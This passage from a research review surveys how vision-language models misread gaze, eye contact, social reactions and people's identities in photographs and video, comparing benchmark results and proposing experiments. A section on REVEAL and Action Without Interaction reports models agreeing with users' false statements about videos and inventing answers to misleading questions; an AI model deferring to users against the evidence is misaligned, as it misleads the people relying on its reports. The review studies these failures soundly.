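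To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Gaze-LLE on 70% of their combined 2,260 photographs without changing its architecture. The next table compares its scores on held-out photographs with those the formula gives for a model that ignores the eyes.

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent, if it ignored the eyes | Incongruent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 28% |
| Gaze-LLE before fine-tuning | 63% | 17% | 16% |
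| Gaze-LLE after fine-tuning | 70% | 14% | 34% |

Before fine-tuning, Gaze-LLE did almost as badly as a model that uses only head direction. Afterwards it scored 20 points higher than such a model would, so it had learned to use the eyes to some extent, but it was still wrong on two thirds of the incongruent photographs.

The experiment shows that better data can reduce the bias without changing the architecture. It is weaker evidence that poor data caused the bias in VLMs, because Gaze-LLE has no language model and receives its pictures differently. The researchers also split the photographs at random, so the same people and objects appear in the training and test sets. Accuracy on the training photographs reached 98%, which suggests that the model memorised much of them.

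Work on specialist gaze models also suggests that training data matters. For *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) filmed 52 people looking at targets around a robot, including one setup in which head and eyes pointed in different directions. Of the five networks tested, only PureGaze performed well in every condition but one, and only when trained on a large dataset with extreme head poses and varied lighting. The researchers attribute this mostly to the diversity of the data. The exception was steeply downward gaze, where every network failed. This matters for eye contact because a toy, a plate or a phone is often well below the other person's face.

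*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs themselves. Its dataset has 489,000 questions with answers about roughly 124,000 photographs, mostly of ordinary scenes. One task is to describe what a person is looking at, and another is to choose the direction of their gaze from eight options. A separate VLM scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The first two rows of the table come from a sample of 1,000 questions, and the others come from the full test set.

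| Model | Description of the object | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.62 | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.56 | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on object descriptions only | 0.60 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on all four tasks | 0.64 | 85.6% |

GPT-5 was slightly better than Gemini-2.5-Pro at describing the objects people looked at, but much worse at naming the direction of their gaze. Full training more than doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on direction but improved its descriptions only a little. Models can apparently often infer what someone is looking at from the scene. For example, a person at a desk is usually looking at the laptop. A plausible answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has read the person's gaze.

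Models showed the same weakness on the third task, giving the coordinates of the gaze point. Qwen3-VL-8B's average error was 28% of the picture's dimensions before training and 7% after. The fourth task was to detect when the question did not identify exactly one person in the picture. A model that misses this describes the gaze of someone it cannot have identified. Without training, models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.75.

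The improvement after training shows that a VLM's architecture does not prevent it from learning gaze direction. Qwen3-VL-8B may still not have learned to read eyes, because head direction is often enough to judge gaze in ordinary photographs. Gaze-LLE reaches human-level accuracy on the collection that VL4Gaze is built from, but it is much less accurate than people on the controlled photographs. Newer specialist models may also rely on the head, including PaGE, which beats humans on seven of nine measures according to *PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

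### From one person and objects to two people

The closest evidence about pairs comes from an older specialist system, not a VLM, that detects mutual gaze in still images. *Boosting Image-based Mutual Gaze Detection using Pseudo 3D Gaze* (Doosti, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system gave high scores to some pairs who were not making eye contact, including people with their eyes closed. The researchers suggest that the part of the system that processes heads does not focus on the eyes. We would expect the same mistake from a model that reads gaze from the head.

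The EyeVLM results, which come from single frames of video, also fit the idea that models read gaze from the head. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised nearly all real eye contact but also reported it in many pairs who were not making it. A model that reads heads would produce these results if people who make eye contact nearly always face each other and many other pairs do too. Even a model that reads heads imprecisely could produce them, because two faces turned towards each other are easy to spot.

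But the same results could have other causes. Qwen3-VL-8B answers yes to most questions about eye contact even without a picture. The wording of the prompt can also suggest the answer. In *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, Lewis and Fu (2026) asked VLMs where a person was looking in frames from three video collections. The prompt gave the centre point of another person's face and told the model to return it if the first person was looking there. InternVL3 returned that point in 93.4% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 81.1%, whether or not it was right. EyeVLM's prompts also give the positions of both heads, which may make a model more likely to answer yes. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since a model that followed it alone would answer yes for every pair.

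As a first check that needs no new footage, a head-pose estimator could sort EyeVLM's cases without eye contact by whether the two heads face each other. If models are reading gaze from the head, most of the false reports should come from pairs whose heads face each other. The evidence would still be ambiguous, because people who face each other are often talking, and a model may report eye contact because of the conversation rather than the head positions.

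A controlled experiment could settle whether models read gaze from the head instead of the eyes. Researchers would film many pairs of actors, varying the direction of each person's head and eyes independently and keeping both people's eyes visible to the camera. People and models would judge the same clips. The models would also answer from single frames, from the question alone, and with prompts that identify the two people by description instead of coordinates.

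If models read gaze from the head, false reports should occur mostly in clips where the heads face each other but at least one person is looking elsewhere. Misses should occur mostly where the eyes meet but a head is turned away, and moving only the eyes should rarely change the answer. If the false reports instead occur because models generally tend to say yes, they should be about as common whichever way the heads point. If the coordinates in the prompt cause them, they should be less common when the prompt omits the coordinates. About 80 independent clips per condition would be enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 40% from one of 20%.

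Comparing clips with single frames would also show whether movement helps. A shift of the eyes may be easier to detect from the change between frames than from the eyes' position in one frame. Even a clear result would not show how many errors come from reading gaze from the head in everyday video, because that depends on how often heads and eyes point in different directions. Zhang and colleagues had no data on this, but they expect small differences to be common because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head.

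## Filling in events that usually happen

A model can report an event just because it usually happens in such a scene. For example, if a clip shows a girl leaning over a birthday cake with lit candles but ends before she blows, a model might still write that she blows them out. The same error can happen with eye contact. People who talk to each other usually make eye contact from time to time, so a model could report it in any conversation, even without misreading anyone's head or eyes.

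### Where the expectation comes from

Some of a model's expectations come from text, through the language prior, and others come from pictures. Most photographs of a person with a bicycle show someone riding it, so a model trained on captioned pictures may report riding whenever the two appear together, even if the person is repairing the bicycle.

A question can also introduce an event that the video does not show. "What did the boy do after his mother waved?" assumes that she waved. If she did not, the model should reject the assumption rather than answer as if she had. Researchers call such an assumption a false premise, and they call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user against the evidence.

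Experiments can partly separate these influences. An expectation learned from text persists when researchers remove the video, an expectation learned from pictures needs the objects to be visible, and the influence of a question changes with its wording. But a single wrong answer can have several causes. If a model answers yes to "Is the man riding the bicycle?" when the man is pumping up a tyre, the text and pictures it learned from and the question may all have contributed.

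### Usual and unusual events

In *EventHallusion*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tried to test expectations from text and from pictures separately. They collected 400 mostly short internet videos and wrote 711 questions about them. To test expectations from text, they showed an everyday event and asked about a different one, such as drinking coffee. To test expectations from pictures, they used videos that show something unusual throughout and asked about the ordinary event that the scene suggests. Another group of videos mixes ordinary and unusual events, as when a woman paddles on a board and then falls into the water. Three annotators had to agree that an event was unusual before the video entered the benchmark.

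The correct answer to the questions in the table's second and third columns is no, so the share of wrong answers is a false positive rate. The last column shows how often a model's free description matched what happened in videos that were wholly or partly unusual.

| Model | False yes, everyday video | False yes, unusual video | Description correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 17% | 48% |
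| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 4% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 8% | 42% | 15% |
| VILA | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28% | 51% | 6% |
| Video-LLaVA | 59% | 69% | 8% |
| VideoChatGPT | 78% | 85% | 4% |

These models are long out of date, so the pattern in their errors is more useful than the rates. Ten of the 11 models gave more false answers about unusual videos than about everyday ones. GPT-4o never accepted a false event in an everyday video, but it accepted about one in six in unusual videos. This fits the idea that models infer familiar actions from familiar objects, although unusual events may also just be harder to recognise. People answered nearly every question correctly. Two of the models recognised the objects in these videos about as well as people did, so their difficulty was with the events.

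Descriptions were much worse than yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o got 92% of all yes-or-no questions right, but fewer than half of its descriptions matched the event. A description can fail by leaving out the unusual event or by replacing it with a usual one, and the score does not distinguish the two. *EventHallusion* proposes a change to decoding that improved yes-or-no accuracy by two or three points.

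### The right scene without the action

*Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) introduces a benchmark called UCF101-AD. Its test set has 3,549 clips that show the setting of a familiar action without the action, such as a person standing at a whiteboard with a marker in hand but not writing. Another 675 clips show the action itself. For each clip, the model chooses among eleven options, one of which is "none".

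Most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time when the action took place, but only 20 to 35% of the time when it did not. The best, VideoLLaMA3-7B, reached 51.5% on the clips without the action. Human participants scored 86.6% on an easier task, in which they only had to judge whether one particular action was absent. The models were mostly small open ones from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

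The correct choice for a clip without the action is always "none", so a model that avoids "none" for any reason would also score badly. But when a random action replaced the expected one among the options, accuracy rose, often nearly to the level for clips with the action. The models could therefore choose "none" when no listed action suited the scene.

Abdullah and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the action was taking place. Every model answered yes more often for clips it had got wrong in the multiple-choice test, usually by 20 to 60 percentage points. The questions all had the same form, so wording alone cannot explain why the false answers cluster in particular clips. The scene in those clips probably suggested the action.

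Step-by-step reasoning mostly lowered accuracy. On clips without the action, the standard version of Kimi-VL was right 29.6% of the time and the reasoning version 20.9%. Ovis2.5 was the exception, improving from 34.1% to 40.4%. Longer reasoning can help a model check the video, but it can also lead the model to infer events that the scene suggests and the video doesn't show.

### Evidence that gets lost inside the model

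A false answer does not show whether the model failed to detect what happened or detected it but answered based on what usually happens. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) introduces five tests to distinguish these cases and applies them to 11 models.

| REVEAL test | What the model has to do | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
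|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | Name the direction in which the camera moves | 98% | 10–20% |
| Cross-frame integration | Combine frames that each show a quarter of the picture | over 92% | 11% |
| Temporal expectation bias | Notice shuffled frames or missing stretches of video | 97% | 31% |
| Language-only shortcuts | Follow a cooking video with its steps rearranged | 95% | 69% |
| Deference to false claims | Reject a user's false statement about the video | 90% | 79% |

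The camera-motion figure is the range across all the models. The cross-frame integration figure is the share of correct answers that stayed correct when black strips hid three quarters of every frame.

Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the failures on camera motion and cross-frame integration to signals that the model never encodes, and the other failures to signals that it encodes and then overrides. Part of their evidence comes from simple classifiers trained on the internal numbers of models from the Qwen family. If a classifier can read a fact from those numbers, the model has encoded it at that point. A classifier working on the visual encoder's output identified the direction of camera motion correctly 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so little of that information enters the model.

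The results were different for whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. A classifier could tell the direction from the encoder's output 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 68% at layer 9 of the language model, but fell to 51% at layer 18. In one example, a reversed video shows melted wax rising until a burnt candle is whole again, and the model describes an ordinary candle burning down.

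The word "overridden" may be too strong. The classifier results show that the direction of time became harder to read in the later layers, but not that an expectation displaced it. A model might also drop information that it has not learned to use. In either case, the encoder had picked up some evidence that was not reflected in the answer.

A larger model was no better at detecting changes to the sequence of frames. When Sethuraman and colleagues inserted foreign objects, changed colours or made similar alterations to the picture, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL detected 19% of them and the 72-billion-parameter version 56%. Both detected only about 3% of shuffled frames and cuts. The meaning of social events depends on their order. A smile is a response to a wave only if it comes after the wave, so a model that rearranges events into their usual order can report an unrelated smile as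 a response.

The language-only test uses cooking videos because recipes have a predictable order. Researchers rearranged the steps, replaced the footage with a black screen or substituted an unrelated video, then asked questions such as which action came last. In 56 to 70% of their errors, the models gave the answer that the text made most likely. Using what a video shows and recognising that a black screen shows nothing are evidently different skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on rearranged videos, with 69% correct, but recognised that a black screen showed nothing only 8.5% of the time. GPT-5-nano recognised the black screen 56% of the time but answered only 24.5% of the questions about rearranged videos correctly.

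The video had much less effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output when the prompt already contained a likely answer. Sethuraman and colleagues measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when a blank screen replaced the real video. On a scale where 0 means no change, the shift was 4.27 with a neutral question and 0.48 when the prompt recited an omelette recipe before asking for the last action.

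### Going along with the question

In the test of deference, the user claims to have studied the video carefully and makes a false statement about it. The statement may swap the order of two actions or replace one with another, such as "mincing" for "slicing". The model must agree or disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 79% of these statements, GPT-5-nano 48%, and the open models between 26% and 41%. Because every statement is false, a model that disagreed with everything would score 100%. The test does not measure how often the models reject true statements.

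Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it accept more false statements from users. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 38% of the false statements before that training and 29% after it. But it already accepted 62% before the training, so learned deference to users cannot be the whole explanation. A model that cannot see the difference between slicing and mincing may accept a false statement because it detects no error. Rephrasing the same statements as neutral questions would show how much the user's confidence increases acceptance.

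A question can mislead even without such pressure. In *Action Without Interaction*, Harari, Sidorov and colleagues (2025) showed models short sequences of hands and objects, told them that each sequence showed an interaction, and asked for the frame in which it began or ended. In the control sequences, no hand touched or let go of anything. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash named a frame every time and explained their choice. In 18% of trials, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported no event. The prompt asked for a frame number and did not mention the possibility of no event, so the models were partly following instructions. Two people given the same task handled 70% of the control sequences correctly.

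When Harari and colleagues removed the pictures or replaced them with blank ones, the models did reject the question, answering that the images were missing and giving no frame number. This contrasts with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about black screens in REVEAL. The models differ, but so do the prompts. A model can guess a likely answer from a recipe but not from a request for a frame number. Rejecting a question is also easier when there are no pictures than when one event is missing from an otherwise normal scene.

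### Finding the moment of contact

Harari and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether models can locate the events they describe. A model that recognises "picking up a cup" from the movement should be able to identify roughly when the hand touches the cup, but one that infers the action from a hand near a cup may not.

The researchers had 250 people mark more than 20,000 moments of contact and release in 10,000 videos of everyday actions. They then took 99 ten-frame sequences, each containing one such moment, from 33 of the videos. Every model received all ten frames, so sparse sampling cannot explain the models' errors.

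| | Exact frame | Within one frame |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | near chance | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 31% |
| Guessing | 10% | about 28% |

The same models were good at naming what was in the videos. GPT-5.2 had the correct action among its top five choices for 97% of the videos and named the objects correctly in 94%. Its first choice of action was right only 45% of the time, so it often recognised the general kind of action but not the exact one.

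The models were also poor at locating the contact in the picture. Gemini-3-Pro's boxes contained the right point in 93% of cases, but they were so large or badly placed that their average overlap with a small box around that point was 15%, compared with 71% for people.

Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. People found the exact frame less than half the time, and two worked examples raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 8% to about 20%. A model may also detect the contact but fail to match it to the right frame number. All 99 sequences contain a contact or release, so poor timing is not an event hallucination. But it shows that a correct description of an action is weak evidence that the model detected the moment that defines it.

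### Reactions between children and caregivers

NEST, a benchmark by Huynh and colleagues, tests whether models can follow social exchanges without sound. The models tested on it, however, missed far more reactions than they invented.

NEST has 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds, with 14,024 questions. CHILDES, an archive of research recordings, supplied 736 of the clips, ChildPlay 316, and a coaching programme for parents and teachers 156. The researchers looked for social moments with a gaze model, which picked out frames where people seemed to look at each other or at the same thing. They took about a fifth of the clips from stretches that did not meet this condition. Annotators watched the video without sound, and giving the models transcribed speech raised their accuracy by only about one point.

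In 265 clips, or about 22%, nobody reacts. The question is always "After person A does this, does person B respond?", with the options yes, no and unclear. Other questions ask about the setting, about what people are doing or looking at, and about why or how someone reacted. The table compares scores with and without the video on the publicly available clips.

| Percentage correct (with video / without) | Setting, activity and age | Whether B reacted | Why B reacted | How B reacted |
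|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 79 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83 / 48 | 75 / 25 | 71 / 58 | 60 / 48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89 / 55 | 62 / 23 | 77 / 61 | 58 / 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83 / 49 | 43 / 33 | 72 / 59 | 55 / 46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67 / 42 | 42 / 22 | 55 / 50 | 51 / 50 |

The best models match or beat people at recognising the setting but do worse on social exchanges. Across all multiple-choice questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 76.0%, compared with 87.5% for people.

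The last two columns show how well the models can do from expectation alone. Without the video, most of them still get around half the answers right, while guessing would score 25%. The video adds only one point to Qwen3-VL-8B's score on how someone reacted. Some of this may come from clues in the wording of the answer options, since people wrote the correct answers and a model generated most of the wrong ones. Expectation helps more with causes than with reactions. If a child reaches for a toy, somebody probably offered it, but a child who is offered a toy may take it, push it away or ignore it. People can see the reaction in the video, and they found the question about it the easiest of the four.

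### How many reactions the models miss

For the question of whether B reacted, the table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the score on clips with a reaction and the score on clips without one. Huynh and colleagues also measured precision and recall for different pairs of people and averaged the results over the models.

| | Recall |
|---|---|
| Without the video, all pairs | 15–27% |
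| With the video, two adults or two children | 39–40% |
| With the video, an adult and a child | 54–57% |

Without the video, the models rarely reported that B reacted. Their precision was 51 to 78%, which required little skill. A model that cannot see the clip reports a reaction about equally often whether or not there is one, so its precision is close to the share of clips that contain a reaction. It should also report a reaction in roughly 15 to 27% of the clips without one.

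With the video, the models still missed more than 40% of real reactions between an adult and a child, and about 60% of those between two adults or two children. We can roughly estimate how many reactions they invented from their recall and their balanced accuracy, which averaged 57.5% over the 17 models. If recall was between 39 and 57%, the models must have correctly answered "no" in about 58 to 76% of the clips without a reaction. They could have invented a reaction in at most 24 to 42% of those clips, and in fewer if some of their other answers were "unclear". NEST has more than three times as many clips with a reaction as clips without one, so the models missed at least three times as many reactions as they invented.

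This is strong evidence against the idea that models assume an interaction whenever two people appear together. It does not contradict the results on missing actions, because the clips differ. UCF101-AD and EventHallusion use scenes that suggest the event as strongly as possible. Many of NEST's clips without a reaction show people paying little attention to each other, which makes a false yes less likely. Real reactions can be as slight as a glance or a change of posture, and even people familiar with the task scored only 79% on this question.

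Huynh and colleagues suggest that models use age as a shortcut to work out who is doing what. Two children may be harder to tell apart than an adult and a child. The higher recall for adult-child pairs could also have another cause. Models may have learned that parents and children usually respond to each other, and so answer yes more often about an adult and a child whether or not there was a reaction. Recall alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the false positive rate for each kind of pair would help to decide.

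### Why the default answer changes

Qwen3-VL-8B said yes to most of Wang and colleagues' eye-contact questions even without the picture. NEST includes the same model, and without the video it behaved very differently. Suppose it answers yes with probability p and no with probability q, regardless of what the clip shows. Then

balanced accuracy = (p + q) / 2.

Its score of 21.5% means that p + q is about 43%, so it answered "unclear" more than half the time and "yes" at most 43% of the time. This calculation assumes that the question contains no useful hints, but a small error in that assumption would not bring p + q close to 100%. Several other models had similarly low scores without the video. The default that Huynh and colleagues describe as "no reaction" therefore consists partly of "unclear" answers, which are the right response when a model has no video.

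A large part of the explanation is probably that NEST offers "unclear" as an answer, whereas the eye-contact test counts every answer as yes or no. The content of the questions may matter too. Singling out two heads and asking whether the people look at each other may suggest that they do, while "Does person B respond?" leaves more open the possibility that B does nothing. No experiment has yet varied the answer options and the question content separately.

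The default answer depends on both the model and the wording of the question. The text-only model Qwen3-8B almost always answered no to the same eye-contact questions. A blind baseline from one study therefore cannot be used for another, even when both studies use the same model.

When models are given pictures or video, their errors tend in the same direction as the answers they give without them. Qwen3-VL-8B reports too much eye contact in single frames, and the models in NEST report too few reactions. The models may fall back on their default answers when the visual evidence is weak. But each result has another possible explanation, because heads that face each other look like eye contact and brief reactions are easy to miss.

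Asking opposite questions about the same clip would help to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could ask whether the child responds to her father and, separately, whether she ignores him. A model that relies on the video should answer yes to one question and no to the other. If both answers are the same, they depend more on the form of the question than on what the child does.

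## Naming or tracking the wrong person

A model can recognise an act correctly and still report a false event by attributing the act to the wrong person. Suppose a grandmother sits at a table with her grandsons Leo and Max, who are wearing the same football shirt. She looks at Leo, Leo looks at his phone, and Max looks at her, so nobody is making eye contact. If the model confuses the boys when it reports where each of them is looking, it will say that Leo is looking at his grandmother and Max is looking at the phone. Since she is looking at Leo, the report then implies that she and Leo are making eye contact.

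| Look in the video | Look in the model's account |
|---|---|
| Grandmother → Leo | Grandmother → Leo |
| Max → grandmother | Leo → grandmother |
| Leo → phone | Max → phone |

In the model's account, the grandmother and Leo look at each other. The model got the target of every look right and mixed up only the boys.

The swap creates a false report of eye contact because it is inconsistent. If the model called Leo "Max" and Max "Leo" throughout, it would report that the grandmother was looking at "Max" while "Leo" looked at her, which is not eye contact. An inconsistent swap can also hide real eye contact. If Leo had been looking at his grandmother and Max at the phone, the model would have reported that Leo was looking at the phone. When she looks at Leo, he is probably more likely than Max to be looking at her, so in scenes like this one swaps would hide eye contact more often than they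 create a false report of it.

Errors about people take three forms. A model may merge two people into one, calling both brothers "the boy", or split one person into two, for example when someone leaves the picture and returns. It may swap who did what to whom, as in the table. It may also attach a detail from one part of a long video to another, for example by reporting that Leo looks at his grandmother now when he does so ten minutes later. All of these except splitting could produce the same false report. Splitting tends to hide eye contact because the model assigns the look and the returned look to different people.

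### Recognising the same person across shots

Keeping track of people is difficult even for human viewers. In *Identity-Aware Multi-Sentence Video Description*, Park, Darrell and Rohrbach (2020) replaced the characters' names with blanks in written descriptions of film clips. For each set of up to five consecutive clips, people had to decide which blanks referred to the same character. Their score was the share of pairs of blanks they correctly marked as the same person or different people.

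| | Median of three people | Best of three people |
|---|---|---|
| With the video | 87% | 96% |
| Descriptions only | 70% | 85% |

The 96% is based on the best of three people's scores for each of the 200 sets, so one person would probably score lower. Park and colleagues' system used the video and scored 70%, about the same as people who saw only the descriptions. When all three people failed, the scene was usually crowded or the description ambiguous. One ambiguous description was "[...] gives [...] a look", where either character could be the one looking.

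VLMs often lose track of people when writing their own descriptions. *Addressing the ID-Matching Challenge in Long Video Captioning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 374 clips, each with about 30 selected frames and eight people. Annotators recorded which frames each person appears in. GPT-4o then matched mentions of the same person in the captions.

The main measures, precision and recall, use pairs of frames that show the same person. A woman who appears in frames 1, 4, 7 and 9 gives six pairs. If the caption splits her into two women, one in frames 1 and 4 and the other in frames 7 and 9, only two of the six pairs remain, so recall falls to 33% while precision stays at 100%. If the caption instead merges her with a second woman, who appears in frames 2 and 5, it gives 15 pairs, of which seven are correct, so precision falls to 47% while recall stays at 100%. A third measure,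 sequence similarity, matches each person in the caption with a person in the video and counts the frames they share.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | about 50% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o, people described by 36 features | 75% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, people described by 11 selected features | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5, full set of features | 47% | 15% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5, selected features | 95% | 40% |

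For every 100 real pairs, GPT-4o's basic captions contained about 15 and added about 15 false ones. With the selected features, the captions contained 80 and added about eight false ones. The basic captions split one person into two much more than they merged two people into one, and the improvement came mostly from less splitting. Some of the splitting may be a matter of wording, because the scoring counted two mentions as the same person only if the later one referred back to the earlier one, for example with "he" or "the same man". A caption that mentioned "a man in a grey suit" twice would count as describing two men.

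None of the three measures would detect the swap between Leo and Max, because they record only frame numbers. If both boys appear in frames 2 and 4 and the caption swaps them in frame 4, the pairs stay the same. Detecting the swap requires checking who took part in each reported action.

RICE, the method behind the improvement, gives the model four frames at a time so it can compare people's appearance directly instead of relying on earlier text. The model describes everyone using a fixed list of features, such as hair length, clothing colour and accessories, and uses only these features to link people from one group of frames to the next.

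Yang and colleagues chose the features by inserting 36 candidates into captions that otherwise did not describe the people, then keeping the 11 that most reliably led GPT-4o to identify two mentions as the same person. GPT-4o did so 97% of the time when all 11 matched, and 25% of the time when all 11 matched but four to eight other features differed. The method could therefore merge people who look alike. The study did not address people who change clothes and whose faces are hard to see.

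RICE ignores people's actions and settings because these details can lead a model to mistake different people for the same person. Yang and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs, ten each of ten well-known people. They chose photographs in which different people shared an action or setting, but each person's own actions or settings varied. GPT-4o described each photograph separately, then used only the descriptions to judge whether two photographs showed the same person.

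When GPT-4o judged by actions or settings, it often matched different people and missed real matches. It did best when it used only appearance, better than when it could use the full descriptions. The choice of photographs made actions and settings misleading, so the test does not measure how often they mislead a model in ordinary video. Within one continuous scene, where someone is sitting can be a good clue to who they are.

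If a question names someone, the model also has to know which person has that name. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models in what order a character changed outfits during a television episode. They then replaced the name with another character's and left the video and answer options unchanged. Different characters usually wear different outfits, so a model that used the name should usually have changed its answer. The models changed their answers in only 4 to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the series.

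In *The Big Bang Theory*, the models changed their answers in 7 to 17% of cases when the new character had the same gender and in 20 to 43% when the gender differed. They apparently used the name mainly as a clue to gender. Doubling the number of frames raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 37% to 46% but did not make it more responsive to the name. The models may never have linked the names to faces, so these results do not prove that they lost track of people. The options also did not always include the correct order for the new character.

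### Swapping who did what to whom

A model may attribute one person's action to another even when both people stay in view. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 questions about five-second film clips. Each clip has a red box around one person and a blue box around another. The question is what the person in the blue box is doing, and one of the three wrong options is what the person in the red box is doing. If a model's errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, a third of them would name the other person's action. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

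| Model | Correct | Errors that name the other person's action | The same errors as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 45% | 15% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66% | 43% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 28% | 12% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 52% | 53% | 26% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34% | 52% | 34% |
| Guessing | 25% | 33% | 25% |

On a sample of 250 questions, people were right 92% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 76% of the time. In 13 of the 16 models analysed, more than a third of the errors named the other person's action. This pattern may not hold for all kinds of video. In a pilot with 500 questions about volleyball, only 16 to 24% of three models' errors named the other player's action, though nobody had checked those questions by hand.

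Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three exceptions, reported eye contact in about 41% of the single-frame pairs that had none, so a general tendency to swap people is probably not the main reason for those false reports. But the eye-contact test identified people by coordinates, which may cause more confusion than boxes. Five other models lost 10 to 19 points on the questions about actions when coordinates from the middle of the clip replaced boxes that followed the person.

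Models are also more likely to mix people up when there are more people in the picture. Another set of questions asks how two people are interacting, and some of the wrong options reverse their roles. Faure and colleagues compared two ways of indicating which people a question is about: drawn boxes and descriptions such as "second person from the left". Accuracy was lower with descriptions than with boxes, by about 1 to 4 points in scenes with two people and by 8 to 13 points in scenes with four.

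A description can also score well when it reverses who did what. *InterRole* (2026) tested models that describe what two people do together from a separate record of each person's movements. Swapping the two records changed the earlier models' scores for similarity to the reference text by at most 0.029, compared with 0.214 for the system that *InterRole* introduces. The measure can therefore register a swap, but the earlier models' descriptions depended very little on which person did what.

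### Details from another part of the video

In a long video, a model may recognise a detail correctly but attach it to the wrong event. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 videos, averaging about 11 minutes, that each contain several separate events, such as a news programme or a series of goals. The model has to say whether each of three captions for an event is completely correct. One caption is correct, one includes a detail from another event in the same video, and one includes a detail that appears nowhere in the video.

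A model passes a pair if it accepts the correct caption and rejects the altered one. If it often rejects invented details but accepts details from elsewhere in the video, it is probably confusing events. With In as the share of pairs it passes when the detail comes from the same video, and Out as the share when the detail is invented,

ratio = (Out − In) / (1 − In).

Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 14.4% of the pairs with details from the same video and 22.0% of those with invented details. Mixing up events therefore caused an estimated (0.220 − 0.144) / (1 − 0.144), or about 9%, of its failures on the pairs with details from the same video. The pass rates in the table are averages over four kinds of detail.

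| Model | Passed, detail from the same video | Passed, invented detail | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51% | 56% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30% | 34% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 22% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18% | 18% | 0.2% |

A model that guessed would pass 25% of pairs. Most models did worse because they tended to give the same answer to both captions. A low ratio therefore does not indicate a good model, as GPT-4o's results show. Gemini-2.5-Flash also wrote the first drafts of the captions, which may have helped it.

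The difference between the two pass rates is an imperfect measure of confusion between events. For general statements, such as who is winning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 17% of the pairs with details from the same video and 11% of those with invented details. Confusion between events cannot explain the lower pass rate for invented details, so the invented statements may have been more plausible.

The supplement to the CVPR 2026 version of *ELV-Halluc* includes an example about a tennis match between Novak Djokovic and Stefanos Tsitsipas. One altered caption replaced Tsitsipas with a player from another part of the video, so it described a rally between two players who were not playing each other. All five models shown accepted it. Four of the five rejected a version with Rafael Nadal, who appears in none of the video's captions.

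In the four models examined, the ratio tended to rise with the number of events in a video. It was highest for visual details such as colours and lowest for general statements. More frames usually raised accuracy but also the ratio, probably because they give the model more details to mix up. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower ratios.

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer correct captions to ones with details from elsewhere in the same video. This lowered the ratio from 8.3% to 6.0%, but average accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 16.2%. Training against invented details did not lower the ratio. A newer video system, *EVA* (2026), has a ratio of 5%.

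### Testing identity and gaze together

No study seems to have measured identity swaps and gaze errors together. *ActionLens* comes closest because it tests both actions and gaze, though separately. It has 896 gaze questions about five-second clips, and for each one the model must decide whether one, both or neither of two marked people is watching someone. The best model, GPT-5.2, answered 47% of a sample of 250 questions correctly, compared with 90% for people and 25% for guessing.

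The published accuracy does not show which wrong answers the models gave. In about half of the clips, exactly one of the two people is watching someone. If a model answers "both" for one of these clips, it has reported a look that did not happen, and if it answers "neither", it has missed the real one. If it names the wrong person, it may have swapped the two people or made two separate gaze errors. Faure and colleagues released the models' answers, so other researchers could count each kind of error without rerunning the models.

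A new experiment could separate swaps from gaze errors by changing only how easy people are to tell apart. *ROLECUE* (2026) does something similar for actions, using 192 generated pictures in which a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt exchange roles. For gaze, researchers could film three people twice, with the same glances and positions, once in matching shirts and once in different colours. If models report more false eye contact when the shirts match, they are confusing the people. If the shirts make no difference, the errors probably come from misreading gaze or from expecting eye contact.

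## Measuring invented events in answers and descriptions

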